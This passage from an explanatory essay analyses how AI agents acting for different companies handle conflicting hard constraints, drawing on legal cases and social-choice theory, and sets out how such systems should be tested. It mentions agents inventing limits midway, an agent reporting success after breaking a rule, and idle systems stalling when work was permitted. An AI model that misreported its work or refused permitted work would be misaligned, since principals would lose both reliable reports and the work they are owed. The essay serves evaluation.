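Under **signed mandates**, each operator signs a dated list of hard constraints and files it with a third party before talks begin, so an agent can't invent a limit halfway through. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a governance model that records every delegation from one agent to another in a form that others can verify cryptographically. Such a record would help if the supplier's agent handed the talks to a second agent. But a signature proves only that the principal imposed the limit. A company can sign an exaggerated limit in advance, and the signature may make the exaggeration more convincing.

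If the supplier cites a law as the reason for a constraint, the hospital can look it up, but "company policy" is harder to check. Knowing the reason also helps the agents find another way to serve the same purpose, though stating it may reveal information that the supplier wants to protect.

**Audit.** An auditor can compare a claimed limit with past deals. A supplier that accepted 15 days from another customer last month does not have a firm minimum of 30, unless its circumstances have changed. The false claim gains the supplier 12 points against an honest hospital. If auditors examine one claim in ten and catch every false claim they examine, the penalty must exceed 120 points to deter the false claim.

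**Charging for refusals.** A platform could charge a company whenever its hard constraint rules out an offer. A charge of more than 12 points would remove the gain in this example, but it would also fall on a supplier with a real minimum of 30 days. The platform could exempt limits imposed by statute so that companies aren't charged for obeying the law, but this would give them a reason to look for statutes to cite.

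### Two laws that conflicted over one contract

In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions, which included penalties for foreign companies that dealt with certain Iranian banks. Telekom Deutschland provided telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of one such bank, Bank Melli Iran. Telekom Deutschland's parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. In November 2018 Telekom Deutschland moved to end the contracts. But a 1996 European regulation, the blocking statute, forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions it lists.

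Bank Melli sued, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2021 that the prohibition applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it acted to comply with the sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a national court can annul the termination, but must first consider whether the company's losses would be disproportionate and whether the company had asked the European Commission for permission to comply.

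So continuing the service risked American penalties, while stopping it because of the sanctions broke European law. An agent managing the account could not have removed that conflict, however careful it was, but the Commission could, because the regulation lets it grant exemptions. The European Union also disputes that the United States has the authority to regulate such dealings between European companies and Iran.

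Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that the European Union, the United States and China are developing fundamentally incompatible rules for AI. But many differences between countries' rules are easier to handle than the Telekom case. If one country lets companies keep records for at most 30 days and another sets no limit, a company can obey both by deleting records within 30 days. Obeying both is impossible only where one law requires what the other forbids, or where two requirements can't both be met in practice, so a claim of incompatibility needs checking duty by duty.

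### Why an empty permitted set leaves three exits

Let X be the set of all ways to finish a task, and let Pᵢ be the subset that breaks none of principal *i*'s legitimate constraints. The jointly permitted set J is the intersection of all the Pᵢ. Suppose J is empty.

1. If a method finishes the task, it does so in some particular way, *x*, which belongs to X.
2. Nothing in X lies in every Pᵢ, so at least one principal's Pᵢ does not contain *x*.
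3. By definition, *x* breaks one of that principal's legitimate constraints.

Therefore, no method can both finish the task and keep every constraint. Better models won't change this, because the argument doesn't depend on how intelligent, honest or well informed the agents are.

Choosing between 30 and 90 days by lottery is fairer, but either result still breaks somebody's rule. Alternating between the two numbers breaks each rule in turn.

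That leaves three possibilities: the agents stop without finishing, a principal changes a rule, or an agent breaks a constraint. Changing a rule alters that principal's Pᵢ and may put something into J. Redefining the task counts as changing a rule, because whoever ordered the work has to accept the new definition.

Finding a cleverer solution is not a fourth exit, because it is possible only if J was never empty and somebody had left an option out of X or read a rule too strictly. Escrow in version B is an example. An evaluator should therefore ask how the system established that J was empty.

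### Whether stopping is neutral

Stopping without choosing between the principals is roughly neutral in version B, where both companies keep their protection and either can trade with someone else.

Stopping does not always keep every principal's constraints. In version C, an idle setting still breaks somebody's rule. In the Telekom case, stopping the service was itself the alleged breach. When two of the three agents in Anthropic's turf war gave up, the third user's choice of language took effect by default.

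Even in version B, the companies may not suffer equally. A hospital with six days of gloves left loses more from a halt than a supplier with plenty of other customers. If both know that any disagreement will stop the order, the supplier can wait for the hospital to give way. A company that prefers the current arrangement could also block a change by adding a constraint it knows the other side can't meet.

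Stopping is still a sensible default when the alternative is an agent deciding whose constraint to break. A delayed order is usually easier to fix than lost records, and people can take over the decision. But designers need to specify what "stopped" means for each task. A halt is close to neutral only if it leaves the parties where they started, no rule requires anyone to act, and no outsider depends on the work.

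### The methods compared

The task in versions A and C is to settle on a retention period, and in version B it is to complete the order. The third column shows which company's constraint holds.

| Method | Does the task finish? | Whose constraints hold? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A** | | | |
| Prior checking | Yes, once the agents pick a period from 14 to 30 days | Both | Both reveal their limits |
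| Restricted rules | Yes, at 30 days | Both | The hospital, which would prefer a shorter period |
| Precedence | Not by this alone, as the rules don't conflict | Both | Both, if the agents go on trading offers |
| Detection with rollback | Not by this alone | Both | Both wait |
| Negotiation | Yes, at 18 days in the worked example | Both | Each gives up part of what it prefers |
| Escalation | Yes | Both | Reviewers, who make a choice the agents could have made |
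| **Version B** | | | |
| Prior checking | No, but the companies learn of the conflict before ordering | Both | The hospital has no gloves and the supplier no sale |
| Restricted rules | Yes, if the supplier withdraws its rule | The hospital's | The supplier, which risks not being paid |
| Precedence | Yes, in the winner's order of steps | The winner's | The loser, which gives up its protection |
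| Detection with rollback | No, the new order deadlocks too | Both | Both, for longer with every retry |
| Negotiation | Yes, if both principals approve escrow | Both, as their principals interpret them | Whoever pays the escrow fee |
| Escalation | Yes, if a principal changes or reinterprets a rule | Both, as amended | The company that gives way, and both while they wait |
| **Version C** | | | |
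| Prior checking | No, but the companies learn of the conflict before sharing records | Both, while the shared system stays off | Both do without it |
| Restricted rules | Yes, at 30 days, if the supplier may drop its minimum | The hospital's | The supplier, which loses older records or stays off the platform |
| Precedence | Yes, at the winner's number | The winner's | The loser |
| Detection with rollback | No, the resets resume | At most one at a time | The supplier permanently, if deletions run at 30 days |
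| Negotiation | No, the talks fail | At most one | The company that the remaining value harms |
| Escalation | Yes, if a principal changes a rule or both accept separate records | Both, as amended | The company that changes its rule, or both if they pay for separate records |

When a contract sets precedence, the losing company gives up just as much, but it has agreed to do so. Detection with rollback does poorly in this table because in none of the three versions are the agents competing for a resource.

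### When each principal controls part of the outcome

A system can respect each principal's control over its own part and still produce a result that all of them dislike, a problem the economist Amartya Sen found in a theory of voting and rights. This could happen in version C even with separate records, which seem to remove the conflict because each company then controls only its own copy.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the idea that some matters are a person's own business. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly should be up to you, even if most people would prefer you to do otherwise. He considered rules that choose an outcome from everyone's preferences, and asked whether any could meet three conditions:

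- the rule works whatever people happen to prefer;
- if everyone prefers one available outcome to another, the rule does not choose the other (the Pareto principle);
- at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes (minimal liberalism).

Sen proved that no rule can meet all three. To see why, suppose the hospital and the supplier keep separate copies of the delivery records, and neither has a hard constraint. Each may choose to keep its own copy for 30 or 90 days. The hospital would rather keep its own copy for 30 days, but it cares more that the supplier's copy, which names hospital staff, is gone by day 30. The supplier would rather keep its own copy for 90 days, but it cares more that the hospital keeps its signed receipts for 90, because they are the best evidence in a dispute.

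| Hospital's copy | Supplier's copy | Hospital's ranking | Supplier's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 1st | 4th |
| 90 days | 30 days | 2nd | 2nd |
| 30 days | 90 days | 3rd | 3rd |
| 90 days | 90 days | 4th | 1st |

The hospital has the final say over its own copy and always prefers 30 days for it, which excludes both rows where its copy lasts 90. The supplier always prefers 90 days for its own copy, which excludes the row where both copies last 30. That leaves only "hospital 30, supplier 90". But both companies prefer "hospital 90, supplier 30", so the Pareto principle excludes the one remaining row too, and no outcome is left.

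Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that rights can conflict even without the Pareto principle, if each person has the final say over every pair of outcomes that differ only in that person's own affairs. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, analyses such a case, in which two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first wants their shirts to differ in colour and the second wants them to match.

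1. Both wear white, so the first person changes to blue.
2. The colours differ, so the second person changes to blue.
3. The colours match, so the first person changes to white.
4. The colours differ, so the second person changes to white, and they are back where they began.

This is a livelock between people who have no hard constraints and choose only their own shirts. Peleg proved that under any procedure that gives each person free choice of a shirt and no other power, these preferences leave no outcome that both people would leave unchanged.

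Taking turns would end the changes, but Peleg shows that it also shifts power. If the second person chooses after seeing the first person's shirt, she can always make the shirts match, a power that the right to choose her own shirt did not give her. Similarly, when agents take turns over linked settings, the one that moves last may gain control over how the settings combine.

### Replies to Sen and Gibbard

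One reply to Sen's problem is to restrict the preferences that count. Julian Blau showed that, with two people, the problem arises only if they have "nosy" preferences, which put more weight on the other's affairs than on their own. Sen himself suggested that liberty may depend on people learning to respect one another's personal choices. This works better for sleeping positions than for companies. The hospital cares about the supplier's copy because it names the hospital's staff, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss that concern as nosy. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that a version of the paradox also affects the republican idea of freedom, and that restricting preferences does not easily solve that version either.

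A second reply, which Gotoh and colleagues trace to the philosopher Robert Nozick, treats a right as control over one's own actions. The supplier may set its own copy to 90 days, and nobody has to rank whole outcomes on its behalf. This is close to how software permissions work, so it suits AI agents well. It avoids the contradiction because each company just acts, but they end up with "hospital 30, supplier 90" instead of the outcome both prefer. Gotoh and colleagues note that later researchers found several versions of Sen's conflict even with rights described this way. They also point out that somebody still has to assign the rights. In version C, where the setting is shared, neither company has its own part to control until somebody does.

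The companies could also trade their rights. The hospital could promise to keep its copy for 90 days if the supplier deletes its own after 30 days, and both would gain. Gibbard's solution uses a similar idea. A person gives up the right to choose *x* over *y* if insisting on *x* could lead, through other people's rights and unanimous wishes, to something they like no better than *y*.

Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, used Gibbard's own example to prove that people can manipulate this solution. Edwin would most like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, next to stay single, and least of all to marry the judge. If both are honest, Edwin exercises his right to stay single, and Angelina stays single too. But if Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than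 stay single, Edwin's staying single would lead to her marrying the judge, so the rule takes away his right to stay single and she marries Edwin. If Edwin responds by falsely claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself, he keeps his right and she marries the judge, the outcome they both ranked last.

Their false claims work much like the overstated limits in version A, where one side gains by bluffing alone but the deal fails if both sides bluff. A contract to trade rights needs the same checks as a claimed constraint, plus each principal's approval. It can't cover a right that the law forbids the principal to trade.

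The remaining reply is to give up the Pareto principle in such cases and accept that the parties will sometimes miss an improvement. Someone judging agents would then treat a missed improvement as a smaller failure than a broken constraint and record it separately.

Sen's and Gibbard's results are only partly relevant to stalls between companies. They concern preferences, and they assume a rule that must choose something from every set of options. That requirement doesn't apply to a system that may stop when no permitted outcome exists. The results apply most closely where each principal controls one of several linked settings and cares how the others are set. An evaluator should not expect a method to guarantee both that every principal keeps full control and that every improvement they would all accept is made.

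### What a test should record

A good set of tests includes cases with a permitted outcome and cases without one. The right answer differs between them.

| What the system does | A permitted outcome exists | No permitted outcome exists |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes without breaking a constraint | Correct | Error in the test or its scoring |
| Finishes by breaking a constraint | Violation | Violation |
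| Stops and reports that the rules conflict | False alarm | Correct |
| Neither finishes nor reports a conflict | Stall | Stall |

Suppose a test set has 50 cases like version A and 50 like version B. One system never acts, and another always accepts the supplier's terms. The idle system breaks no rules but stalls in all 100 cases. The compliant system finishes all 100 but breaks the hospital's rule in 50. The idle system would rank first on obedience and the compliant one on completed work, so a tester needs separate counts of stalls and violations. One run can add to both counts, as in version C, where the agents can stall while the setting breaks one company's rule and then another's.

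Some test cases should give a decisive fact to only one agent. Anthropic divided facts among groups of four agents so that the shared facts pointed to the wrong option, while the facts held by only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. Similarly, a group could approve a delivery plan that breaks a rule known only to the hospital's agent, if that agent doesn't mention the rule or the others discount it.

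For every run that finishes, the tester should record which principal yielded, whether it gave up a preference or a constraint, and who approved that. The tester should rely on the agents' actions for this record, because an agent may report success after breaking a rule. If two principals have equal standing and one yields in 15 of 20 runs, the split is suspicious, because chance alone would produce one at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. Repeating the runs with the principals' order in the prompt swapped would show whether that order was the cause.

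The Gradient Institute recommends testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. It also recommends combining simulations with data from real use, comparison against suitable baselines, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. For the hospital and the supplier, the first stage could use a copy of the order system in which no payment or deletion is real.

### Why twenty clean runs prove little

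Suppose a system breaks a constraint in a fraction *r* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs in a row without a violation is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

A system that fails once in twenty runs on average has *r* = 0.05. The probability that it passes a 20-run test without a failure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The highest failure rate *r* that is still plausible after *n* runs without a failure is the solution to (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05. At any higher rate, at least one of the *n* runs would fail more than 95% of the time.

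| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1.0% |

A two-sided 95% interval is slightly more cautious and puts the limit for 20 runs at about 16% or 17%, depending on the formula.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs *n* runs without a failure, where 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 runs. Surgeons use a shortcut for the same problem, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). If a doctor has seen no complications in *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit on the complication rate is about 3/*n*. For 300 patients or 300 runs, the limit is 1%. If one run fails, the tester needs about 473 runs in total to support the same claim.

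Each claim needs its own 300 runs of the relevant kind. Clean runs of version A can't support a claim about version C, and a low violation rate doesn't show how often the agents stall, so the tester has to count stalls too.

The weakest assumption is that the runs are independent. Copies of a model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. Suppose a tester runs 30 different cases ten times each, and the system always does the same thing when a case repeats. The 300 runs then provide only as much information as 30, and the upper limit is 9.5%. Varying the wording, the numbers, the models on each side and the order in which the agents act makes the runs more informative, but the result still applies only to the mix of cases the tester chose.
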